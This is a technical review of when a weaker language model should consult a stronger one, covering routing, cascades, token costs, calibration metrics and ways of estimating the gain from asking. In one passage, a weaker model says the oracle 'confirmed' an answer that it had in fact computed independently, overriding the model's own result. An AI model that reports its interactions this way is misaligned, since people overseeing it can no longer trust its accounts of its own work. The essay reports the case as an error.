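# When a Weaker Language Model Should Ask a Stronger One: Consultation Policies, Their Costs and the Role of Calibration

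## What it means for a language model to ask a stronger one

In the usual set-up, a cheap language model works on a task and can also send requests to a more capable and more expensive model, where each reply costs money. The cheap model is called the weaker model, and the one it asks is called the oracle, although it makes mistakes too. The aim is to save money by not paying the oracle's full rate for easy questions, while still using it for hard ones, many of which the weaker model would get wrong alone.

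Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, print the full record of one such request. The problem comes from a mathematics competition: find the largest area of an isosceles trapezoid whose legs have length 1 and whose one base is twice the other, write it as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms, and give $m^2+n^2$. The weaker model, with 7 billion parameters, named the bases $a$ and $2a$, got the height from Pythagoras and arrived at

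$$A = \frac{3a}{2}\sqrt{1-\frac{a^2}{4}}.$$

The weaker model did not work out which $a$ gives the largest area. A helper model of the same size wrote a request that described the trapezoid, gave the formula and asked for a reply in five to seven lines, but left out the part about $m$ and $n$. The oracle squared the expression, treated it as a parabola in $a^2$ and returned $a=\sqrt{2}$. The weaker model put this value into its formula, got an area of $3/2$ and computed the correct final answer, $9+4=13$.

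In a consultation, the weaker model receives advice and continues the task itself. In a hand-over, the stronger model takes the whole question and its answer is final. A lot of published work on saving money with two models concerns hand-overs, and results about one don't necessarily apply to the other.

### Who decides, and when

A router picks a model before either model has done any work. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on about 65,000 comparisons in which people had voted for the better of two chatbot replies. The router uses only the question to estimate the probability that the stronger model's answer would beat the weaker model's, and it sends the question to the stronger model if the estimate reaches a threshold $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ saves money but lowers quality. Only one model runs per question, so the user waits for only one answer, but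 the router has to estimate difficulty from the wording, without seeing an attempt.

A cascade decides whether to consult a stronger model after the weaker one has answered. In *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a small scoring model reads the question and the weaker model's answer, then outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how reliable the answer looks. If the score is above a threshold, the cascade keeps the answer; if it is below, the question goes to the next model. One task was to tell from news headlines which way the gold price was moving. The cascade tried GPT-J first and kept its answer if the score was above 0.96, then tried J1-L with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if both answers scored too low. It cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was about 1.5 points more accurate, which is possible because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on roughly 6% of the headlines. The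 better-known figure from the same work is a saving of "up to 98%" at accuracy equal to the best single model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the two figures don't conflict, because they describe different operating points. Both are based on the models and prices of March 2023.

A cascade's weakness is that it always pays for the weaker model's attempt. If an attempt costs 1 and an oracle answer costs 10, a cascade that passes on a share $e$ of its questions costs $1+10e$ per question, which is cheaper than going straight to the oracle only while $e$ is below 90%. If the attempt costs 5, the limit falls to 50%. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes the same problem with weaker models that fail often, since each failure triggers a complete oracle answer.

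In the trapezoid case, the weaker model itself asked for help halfway through, based on its own unfinished work. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also has the weaker model ask partway through, but without writing a question. The weaker model writes a special command containing a number $n$, generation pauses, the oracle writes the next $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of the solution, and the weaker model continues from there. The oracle receives everything written so far, whereas the oracle of Kim and colleagues receives only the request.

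A model that can't do a step may also be unable to tell that it can't, so *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) has a separate controller decide when to consult the stronger model. The controller follows a long task, such as a software repair, and makes this decision at fixed moments (before the next step, when progress has stalled, and just before delivery). The weaker model still does the work, with any advice added to its instructions.

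These distinctions are less clear in practice, where a formal consultation can leave the oracle to do the whole job. In another record from Kim and colleagues, the weaker model had calculated that two turning gears line up again after 600 seconds. It consulted the oracle to check this, but sent only the original problem. The oracle solved it from scratch and got 36 seconds. The weaker model then reported that the oracle had "confirmed" 36 and gave that as its answer.

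### What a request involves and what it costs

A consultation policy is the written or learned rule for deciding whether to ask on a given problem, when to ask, what to ask, and what to do with the reply. These choices can't be optimised one at a time because, as Kim and colleagues note, the value of asking depends on the question, and the best question depends on when it is asked. If the weaker model had sent the trapezoid request before it had its formula, it would have had to ask for the whole solution or for a plan.

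Asking at the right time doesn't guarantee uptake, meaning that the weaker model acts on the advice. In one coding problem from the same paper, the task is to find the fastest route between cities by company car and train, with at most one switch from car to train. The oracle laid out a sensible method: use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest car routes from the start and the shortest train routes to the destination, then search over the switching city. The weaker model adopted the split into car and train, but it computed the routes with the slower Floyd–Warshall algorithm, and its program leaves out the option of going the whole way by car. Kim and colleagues count the case as a failure to integrate the advice.

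The most visible cost is the fee. Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, so a request costs

$$C = c_{\text{in}}\,|q| + c_{\text{out}}\,|z|,$$

where $|q|$ is the length of the request, $|z|$ the length of the reply, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token. Some providers in 2023 added a fixed fee per request, which Chen and colleagues include as a third term. Kim and colleagues set $c_{\text{in}}=1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=6$, in line with 2026 price lists. A request of 150 tokens with a reply of 200 then costs $150+1{,}200=1{,}350$ units. Attach 6,000 tokens of working to the same request and it costs 7,350, for a reply of the same length.

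The unit used to measure cost can change how methods compare. When Kim and colleagues recalculated cost as the number of calls to the oracle, their method no longer consistently beat systems that hand over whole problems. They regard tokens as the better measure because providers bill by the token and a hard problem can draw a far longer reply than an easy one. I see no reason to doubt this for paid services, but a company that runs its own oracle might care more about calls.

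Besides incurring fees, asking a stronger model halts work until the reply arrives, and the weaker model still needs hardware to run on. Kim and colleagues leave both the delay and the hardware out of their figures and concede that lower fees need not mean a faster system. Asking can also send private data outside the organization. When Kim and colleagues planted invented passwords and keys in coding problems, sending the whole problem exposed the secret every time, while their short requests exposed it in 5.6% of runs.

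### Measuring confidence

Most policies rest on a confidence signal, meaning any number that is supposed to show how likely the weaker model is to be right. The cheapest one comes free with the answer. A language model computes a score $f_y$ for every token $y$ that could come next, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}}}.$$

On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can be used directly to decide whether to ask a stronger model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest cascade, which keeps an answer when this probability is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to the next model. A long answer has hundreds of token probabilities, and it isn't obvious how to combine them.

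Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions and only ever states two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

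$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here it is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. With real data, the result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end.

A signal's ranking power is separate from its calibration. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher signal than a randomly picked wrong one (ties count half). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented model scores about 0.61. If it stated 75% and 55% instead of 90% and 60%, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its AUROC would stay the same because the order of the answers would not change. If it stated 67%, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its calibration error would also be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the signal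 would be no use for choosing which questions to send.

### Measuring what a policy buys

Moving the threshold from "never ask" to "always ask" traces a cost-accuracy curve, with accuracy on one axis and money or the share of questions sent to the oracle on the other. The baseline is to pick those questions at random, which needs no signal. If the weaker model is right on 60% of questions and the oracle on 90%, sending a random share $s$ to the oracle gives an accuracy of $60+30s$ percent. This is the random mixing line, and a policy gains from its signal only if it lies above this line.

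To compare pairs of models with different gaps, Ong and colleagues use the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{r_{\text{policy}} - r_{\text{weak}}}{r_{\text{oracle}} - r_{\text{weak}}},$$

where each $r$ is an average score. Random routing needs about 50% of the calls to recover 50% of the gap. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, their best router needed 13%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four routers trained only on the chatbot votes needed between 54% and 59%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Adding some 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 brought the best of them down to 34%. They put the failure down to training questions that didn't resemble the test questions, so a good curve on one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

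The share of the gap recovered can overstate the oracle's help when the weaker model has also been trained. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the weaker model alone averaged 42.50% on six sets of mathematics problems, the oracle 54.12%, and the two together 49.52%. The pair therefore recovered $7.02/11.62$, or 60%, of the gap, with the oracle writing 1.07% of the tokens. Random mixing would need the oracle for about 60% of the work to do as well, and the reported saving of 98.2% comes from comparing 1.07% with that figure. But the same weaker model reached 44.06% after ordinary training with no oracle, so some of the recovered gap isn't due to the oracle's help. The 1.07% also leaves out the tokens the oracle has to read at each call.

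The share of calls is a poor measure of cost for consultations, because the weaker model keeps running and costing money. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore measure cost on the same scale as success, with 0 for the weaker model alone and 1 for the oracle alone. Random mixing then falls on the diagonal, where the share of the gap recovered equals the cost share, and a policy's merit is its height above that line.

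The perfect router is at the other end of the scale. It is a hypothetical policy that chooses between the models using advance knowledge of which will succeed on each question. No policy that only hands questions over can beat it, but consultation can, because two models working together can solve problems that neither solves alone. Kim and colleagues' system beat the perfect router at several budgets on the competition set that includes the trapezoid problem.

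### Learning from checkable answers

Huang et al. and Kim et al. both train the weaker model by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answer of each attempt (rollout) and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) treats the rollouts on the same problem as a group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely, and limits how much one update can change the model.

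In this scheme, a rollout can also include a request to the stronger model. If rollouts with a request succeed more often than rollouts without one, training makes requests more frequent, though a penalty in the reward for each request counteracts this. The model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout receives the same reward.

### Earlier work

The earliest precursor is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer and which Chow analysed for pattern recognition in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of $c$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, the expected loss from answering is $1-p$, so the classifier should answer when $p$ is above $1-c$. In the example of *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), $c=0.2$ and the threshold is 0.8, so the classifier answers whether $p$ is 0.88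 or 0.96. The rule assumes true probabilities, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it when the scores are only estimates, as a language model's always are. The idea of a limited supply of advice came later, from a separate line of research. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor had one program suggest actions to another that was learning to play Pac-Man, with a cap on the number of suggestions, and found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when it was given. The teacher chose when to give advice, and the aim was faster learning.

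Chen and colleagues brought the cascade to commercial language models with FrugalGPT in 2023, and Ong and colleagues followed with learned routing in 2024. In a 2026 retest by Sowietzki and colleagues, neither beat random mixing on two of three sets of agent tasks. Both systems hand the question over to a stronger model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* made asking in the middle of a task an ordinary product feature by introducing it as a built-in tool call.

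## When asking is worth its price

Suppose the weaker model gets a question right with probability $p$ if it works alone and with probability $q$ if it asks the oracle. The difference $q-p$ is the gain from asking. To compare this gain with the fee, both have to be in the same unit. If a right answer is worth two dollars to the user and a request costs 20 cents, a request costs a tenth of a right answer, so the consultation price is $c=0.10$. Working alone is then worth $p$ on average and asking is worth $q-c$, so asking pays exactly when

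$$q-p>c.$$

Asking the stronger model can make the answer worse. GPT-J got some gold-price headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong, and handing those to GPT-4 would have been a mistake even if it were free.

Many systems never estimate $q$ and ask whenever the weaker model's confidence $p$ is below some threshold. This follows from the rule above if $q$ is the same for every question, because the rule then becomes $p<q-c$ with a fixed right-hand side. If the oracle is right 90% of the time on every question and the price is 0.10, the weaker model should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.80.

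Chow's rule for refusing to answer is the case $q=1$, as if an infallible expert took over for the fee $c$. The classifier refuses an input $x$ when

$$\max_y P(y\mid x)<1-c.$$

Confidence-based cascades use the same form. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing the threshold to fit a budget, so $q$ does not appear.

### Turning a budget into a price

A company is more likely to have a budget than a price. For example, it might allow at most 20% of questions to go to the oracle. If it knew the gain for every question, it could send the 20% with the largest gains. The smallest gain among those questions would then act as the price, because setting that price from the start would have selected the same questions.

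This number, called a Lagrange multiplier in optimisation, measures how much a slightly larger budget would increase success. If raising the share of questions sent from 20% to 21% would add 0.3 points of accuracy, the multiplier is 0.3. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy under such a budget sends a question only when the gain from asking reaches a threshold. The threshold is never below zero, so the policy leaves part of the budget unused rather than send questions on which the oracle would do worse.

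A monetary budget must also cover the weaker model's attempts. If each attempt costs 1 and each oracle answer costs 10, a cascade with an average budget of 3 per question can send at most 20% of its questions to the oracle.

When some requests cost more than others, the list should be sorted by gain per unit of cost. A request that adds 0.30 to the chance of success for one cent then ranks above one that adds 0.50 for five cents. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) derives the same condition for cascades of several models. When the thresholds are optimal, the ratio of expected gain to expected further cost is the same at each one. If it weren't, moving some requests from the threshold with the low ratio to the one with the high ratio would raise accuracy at no extra cost. A search based on this condition came within 0.12 percentage points of the test accuracy achieved by trying every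 possible threshold.

### An example with three kinds of question

Take an invented workload with a price of 0.10:

| Kind of question | Share | $p$ | $q$ | Gain | Gain minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Hard | 25% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.45 |
| Beyond both models | 15% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Without any requests, the weaker model succeeds on $0.60\times0.95+0.25\times0.30+0.15\times0.05=0.6525$ of the questions. The same sum for four policies, minus what each one spends, gives:

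| Policy | Share asked | Success | Spent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 0.6525 | 0 | 0.6525 |
| Always ask | 100% | 0.8095 | 0.1000 | 0.7095 |
| Ask when $p$ is below 0.5 | 40% | 0.7975 | 0.0400 | 0.7575 |
| Ask when the gain exceeds the price | 25% | 0.7900 | 0.0250 | 0.7650 |

Here, the low-confidence rule achieves 93% of the best policy's improvement over never asking. The shortfall comes from questions beyond both models. Asking about them incurs a penalty of 0.015 but raises success by only 0.0075, because the oracle can't answer most of them either. A different threshold wouldn't help. The weaker model is less confident on these questions than on the hard ones, so any threshold that sends the hard questions to the oracle sends these too.

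The loss is worse when few questions may go to the oracle. With a limit of 15%, the low-confidence rule sends only questions beyond both models and reaches a success rate of 0.66. Picking 15% at random would give 0.676, and sending only hard questions would give 0.735. The values of $p$ in this example are exactly right, so better calibration wouldn't fix the problem, and errors in estimating $p$ would add to it.

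At lower prices, between 0.02 and 0.05, it is worth asking the stronger model even about questions that are too hard for both models, and the low-confidence rule is the best policy.

Real workloads include questions that both the weaker and the stronger model get wrong. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) compares small and large models from the same families on tasks in four languages. On Belebele, the large models were 26 to 33 percentage points more accurate than the small ones. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, they were only 9 to 10 points more accurate and still failed on most questions. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the benefit of a larger model is low on easy questions, rises with difficulty and falls again where both models fail. Ranking questions by difficulty therefore puts those where the larger model helps little at the top.

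In other workloads, the low-confidence rule is enough. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tests it on educational assessment, with a small and a large model from each of three families. It says the rule works only if the low-confidence cases are harder for the small model and the large model does better on them. The small models' agreement with human markers was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on the cases they passed to the large model, on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the Claude pair, the small model passed on only 7% of cases, and the pair came close to the large model's accuracy.

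### When the weaker model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when a cascade can rely on the weaker model's confidence. They take two classifiers that are already trained, $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$, and look for a rule $r(x)$ that equals 1 when the second one should answer. The quantity to minimise is the error rate plus the cost of using the second model:

$$R(r)=P(h^{(1)}\text{ wrong},\,r=0)+P(h^{(2)}\text{ wrong},\,r=1)+c\,P(r=1).$$

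To find the best rule, start with the first model answering everything. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the first and second models are right on $x$. Passing on an input $x$ removes an expected error of $1-\eta_1(x)$, adds one of $1-\eta_2(x)$ and costs $c$, so the total changes by $\eta_1(x)-\eta_2(x)+c$. Passing it on helps exactly when this is negative, which gives their Proposition 3.1:

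$$r^*(x)=1\quad\text{when}\quad \eta_2(x)-\eta_1(x)>c.$$

This is the gain rule for a hand-over, with $\eta_1$ in place of $p$ and $\eta_2$ in place of $q$. The first model's confidence can stand in for $\eta_1$, but the rule also requires $\eta_2$, the second model's chance of being right.

Confidence alone still gives the best possible cost-accuracy curve if sorting the inputs by $\eta_1$ gives the same order as sorting them by $\eta_1-\eta_2$. An oracle with the same error rate on every question meets this condition, and so does one whose chance of success falls more slowly than the weaker model's as questions get harder. In the invented workload, $p$ falls by 0.25 between the hard questions and those beyond both models, while $q$ falls by 0.75, so the two orders differ.

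Jitkrittum and colleagues then built three image-recognition settings that break the condition. In one, the first model recognised all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the second was a dog specialist, trained on every dog picture but only 4% or 2% of the others. The confidence rule sent the specialist the images on which the first model had low confidence, including many with no dog in them. In another, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes. The first model had low confidence there, so the cascade used its calls to the second model on images that model couldn't classify either. In the third, most classes had only a tenth as many training images as the others, but the test set was balanced. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, and the smaller model's confidence didn't reflect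 this.

Asking the second model for its confidence would defeat the purpose of a cascade, so they trained a small network to predict the gain from the first model's output alone. For each image in a held-out set, they recorded

$$z=\mathbf{1}[h^{(2)}\text{ right}]-\mathbf{1}[h^{(1)}\text{ right}],$$

which is 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. The average of $z$ over similar inputs is the gain from passing them on, so a network that predicts $z$ well estimates the gain. Training took a few minutes on 5,000 or 10,000 images. They also tried predicting the second model's top confidence, but this is a risky target because the dog specialist could be very confident about pictures that contained no dog.

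The learned rules beat the confidence rule in all three settings. With the dog specialist, the advantage was clearest when the cascade passed on few images. With noisy labels, the learned rules did better over a wide range of budgets, because the network learned not to pass on images where the first model's confidence was extremely low. When both models were ordinary generalists with clean data, the learned rules gained little or nothing. They also had trouble when the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other images, because the gain was harder to predict and the small network fitted its training images but failed on new ones. These results are for image classifiers, so they show that the failures can happen but not how common they are with language models.

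Learning to defer is a related line of theory in which the weaker model and the decision to pass a question on are trained together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a classifier one extra output that means "defer". Their training loss rewards the right class on every example and also rewards deferring on examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier, which is the gain rule at a price of zero. Training both together lets the classifier concentrate on what the expert does badly. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert that was perfect on five of ten classes, their system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when they trained two separate models and compared their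 confidence. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimising such a loss may not find a perfect solution even if the family of models in use contains one. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still starts from the same loss, but for experts whose ability changes over time.

### Estimating the gain before asking

One objection is that $q$ is unknown before the weaker model asks. The model produces some signal about its own answer, but there is no direct evidence about what the oracle would say until the fee is paid.

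The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, though. An error matters only if the estimated gain and the true gain fall on opposite sides of the price, and the loss is then the difference between the true gain and the price. In the invented workload, someone who estimated the gain on hard questions at 0.30, when it is really 0.55, would still ask and lose nothing. Someone who estimated the gain on questions beyond both models at 0.15, when it is really 0.05, would ask by mistake and lose 0.05 per question. With models that predict how an environment will change, noisy estimates of the benefit can also select useful cases, according to *Paired Exact-Reset Evaluation of a Prediction-Derived Medium-to-Full World-Model Cascade* (2026).

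The simplest source of estimates is a record of questions that both models have answered. Bouchard tried this with eight language models on five benchmarks. Two scores used the same numerical representations of the question and answer. One predicted whether the current model's answer was right, and the other predicted the gain from moving to the next model. A third score, which needed no training, averaged how concentrated the model's probabilities were at each token. The table shows how many percentage points a two-model cascade gained over the best single model at the same budget, averaged over budgets.

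| Benchmark | Token probabilities, no training | Trained to predict correctness | Trained to predict the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Predicting the gain beat predicting correctness on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, as the theory suggests. But it beat the untrained score on only three, by at most 1.5 points, and lost on the other two. These results are a fairly weak reason to collect a record of both models' answers where none exists.

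Bouchard also derives a formula for how much the choice of score matters. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the accuracies of the weaker model and the oracle. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC of the weaker model's score for its own answers, and $A_2$ the AUROC of the same score for the oracle's answers. The height of the cost-accuracy curve above the random mixing line, averaged over all shares of questions sent, is

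$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

A score that mostly reflects difficulty will predict both models' failures. Using it to choose questions for the oracle then loses much of its benefit, because the oracle also tends to fail on the questions the weaker model gets wrong. In the invented workload, the weaker model's confidence predicts whether its own answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.91, and whether the oracle's are correct with an AUROC of 0.90. Sorting questions by this confidence beats random mixing by an average of 3.2 points, whereas sorting by gain would beat it by 5.0.

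Bouchard tested this with simulated scores in cascades of up to three models, keeping the AUROC for the first model's own answers at 0.9. As the scores came to depend more on difficulty that all the models shared, the first model's advantage over random escalation fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU, and from 3.9 to −1.1 on MATH. A high AUROC is not enough to show that a signal is good for deciding when to ask. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* recommends measuring, for each question, how often the larger model helped on other questions of similar difficulty. A new signal that does no better than this rate may only be tracking difficulty.

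Noorani and colleagues estimate the gain without any correct answers. They collect several oracle answers to each training question and treat their distribution as if it were the truth. The estimated gain is then

$$S=P(\text{oracle disagrees with the weaker model})-P(\text{oracle disagrees with itself}).$$

If the weaker model answers 600 and the oracle answers 36 ten times out of ten, $S$ is 1. If the oracle gives ten different answers, none of them 600, both probabilities are 1 and $S$ is 0, which is sensible because the oracle is probably guessing. Small predictors then learn to estimate both probabilities from the question and the weaker model's answer, so the decision itself needs no call to the oracle. These are the accuracies when 20% of questions go to the stronger model:

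| Task | Weaker model alone | Trained to predict correctness | Disagreement score $S$ | Gain known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38.0% | 46.0% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| Spider (database queries) | 49.9% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| AceCode (programs) | 44.7% | 50.1% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

The disagreement score achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement on the mathematics problems but only about a third on the programs. Noorani and colleagues also compared the signals directly, measuring the probabilities by repeated sampling instead of predicting them. At budgets up to 40%, even near-exact knowledge of whether the weaker model was right did worse than disagreement with the oracle. This is good evidence that $q$ matters for language models too, and that a better estimate of $p$ can't replace it.

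The method depends on the oracle being a reasonable substitute for the truth. An oracle that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the highest possible score against a weaker model that disagrees with it. On a set of tool-use tasks where the stronger model struggled, subtracting its disagreement with itself made almost no difference.

Other questions are uncertain because they have no single right answer. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits the weaker model's expected loss into a reducible part, which asking the oracle would remove, and an irreducible part. Asking is worthwhile when the reducible part is larger than the fee, unless declining to answer would lead to a lower total loss.

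The method uses several independent labels for each input to separate uncertainty that a better model could remove from uncertainty that no model could. Suppose a classifier gives 50% to each of two labels on a large group of inputs. If two people who label the same input always agree, the answer is clear and a better model could find it. If they disagree half the time, no model can do better than chance. The method is limited to classification and needs the extra labels, and its main results assume that the oracle's probabilities are the true ones. It helped most when the two kinds of uncertainty weren't strongly correlated, which is also when low confidence alone is a poor guide to the gain from asking.

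In translation, the gain from asking can be estimated with even less information. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes RouteLMT, a system that uses the smaller model's internal representation of the source text to predict how much better the larger model would translate it, before either model has translated anything.

All of these estimates are for hand-overs, where $q$ is the oracle's own chance of being right. In a consultation, $q$ is the weaker model's chance of success after receiving advice, so it also depends on what the weaker model asks and whether it uses the reply. An oracle that would solve 85% of the hard questions itself may raise the weaker model's success on them to only 60%. The gain is then 0.30 instead of 0.55, so asking is no longer worth a price of 0.40. To estimate the gain from a consultation, a developer has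 to run the weaker model on the same problems with and without advice. Reinforcement learning can build that comparison into the reward.

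## How a weaker model signals that it may be wrong

To estimate the gain from asking, a consultation policy needs a signal of how likely the weaker model is to be right. This signal can be the probability the model assigns to its text, its stated confidence, agreement among several attempts, its check of its own answer, a special token trained for the purpose, or a reading of its internal activations.

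### Probability of the generated text

A language model gives each token it writes a probability, based on the question $x$ and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product becomes tiny for long answers, so programs add the logarithms instead, and some then divide by the number of tokens $n$:

$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{n}.$$

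This signal is free but requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer. Both versions also depend on the length of the answer. Take three invented answers:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum | Average | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 tokens at 0.80 | −0.45 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| B | 20 tokens at 0.95 | −1.03 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | −2.49 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

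The sum ranks B below A, although every token in B is more probable, because each extra token lowers the sum. The average ranks A last, so a policy that could send only one answer to the oracle would send A and keep C, which contains one low-probability token. If that token is the name or date the user asked for, C is probably the worst of the three answers.

Gupta and colleagues found both biases in FLAN-T5, a family of Google models from 2022. In French-to-English translation, using the sum sent mostly long translations to the stronger model, while using the average sent mostly short ones. Length is still somewhat useful as a warning sign, since the longest translations often repeated the same phrase over and over.

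Their remedy was to sort the token probabilities and use a quantile as the score. Quantile 0 is the lowest probability, which singles out C in the example and singled out repetitions and unknown characters in the translations. The 0.8 quantile is the value that 80% of the tokens fall below. It tended to hand over short translations, because the model usually became more certain as a translation went on. No single quantile worked on every task, so they also trained a small network on the quantiles, the sum and the average to predict the benefit of handing over. The table shows how far each score raised the area under the cost-accuracy curve compared with random choice, in percent:

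| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest | 0.8 quantile | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| WMT (French to English) | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

Of 17 tasks, the trained network did worse than random choice on only one, by 0.2%. The models are old, but the length bias comes from the arithmetic and can affect any model.

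Token probabilities measure how well each word fits, not whether the statement is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word fits naturally.

Training a model to be a chat assistant distorts the probabilities further. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after this training. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The worst case was Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, whose calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42 even though its accuracy rose from 49% to 58%.

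Platt scaling can repair part of this. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, average the raw scores of the chosen tokens (before softmax) to get $\bar z$ and convert it to a confidence

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\bar z+b)}},$$

where they fit $a$ and $b$ to a set of answers already marked right or wrong. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this cut the calibration error on new MMLU questions from 0.183 to 0.090. With a positive $a$, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

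### Confidence stated in words or percentages

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in its answer, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase such as "somewhat high". This uses a few extra tokens and works with any model that returns text.

When Xiong and colleagues asked models available in 2023 to state their confidence as a percentage, most of the numbers lay between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five. Averaged over eight tasks, the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones using this confidence ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4. Calibration error can be low even when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was right 93.6% of the time and had a calibration error of only 0.064, but its confidence was no help in finding the wrong answers because it stated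 100% for every answer.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the result $r_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

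$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-r_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets 0.1875. These are some of the results:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
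| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 |
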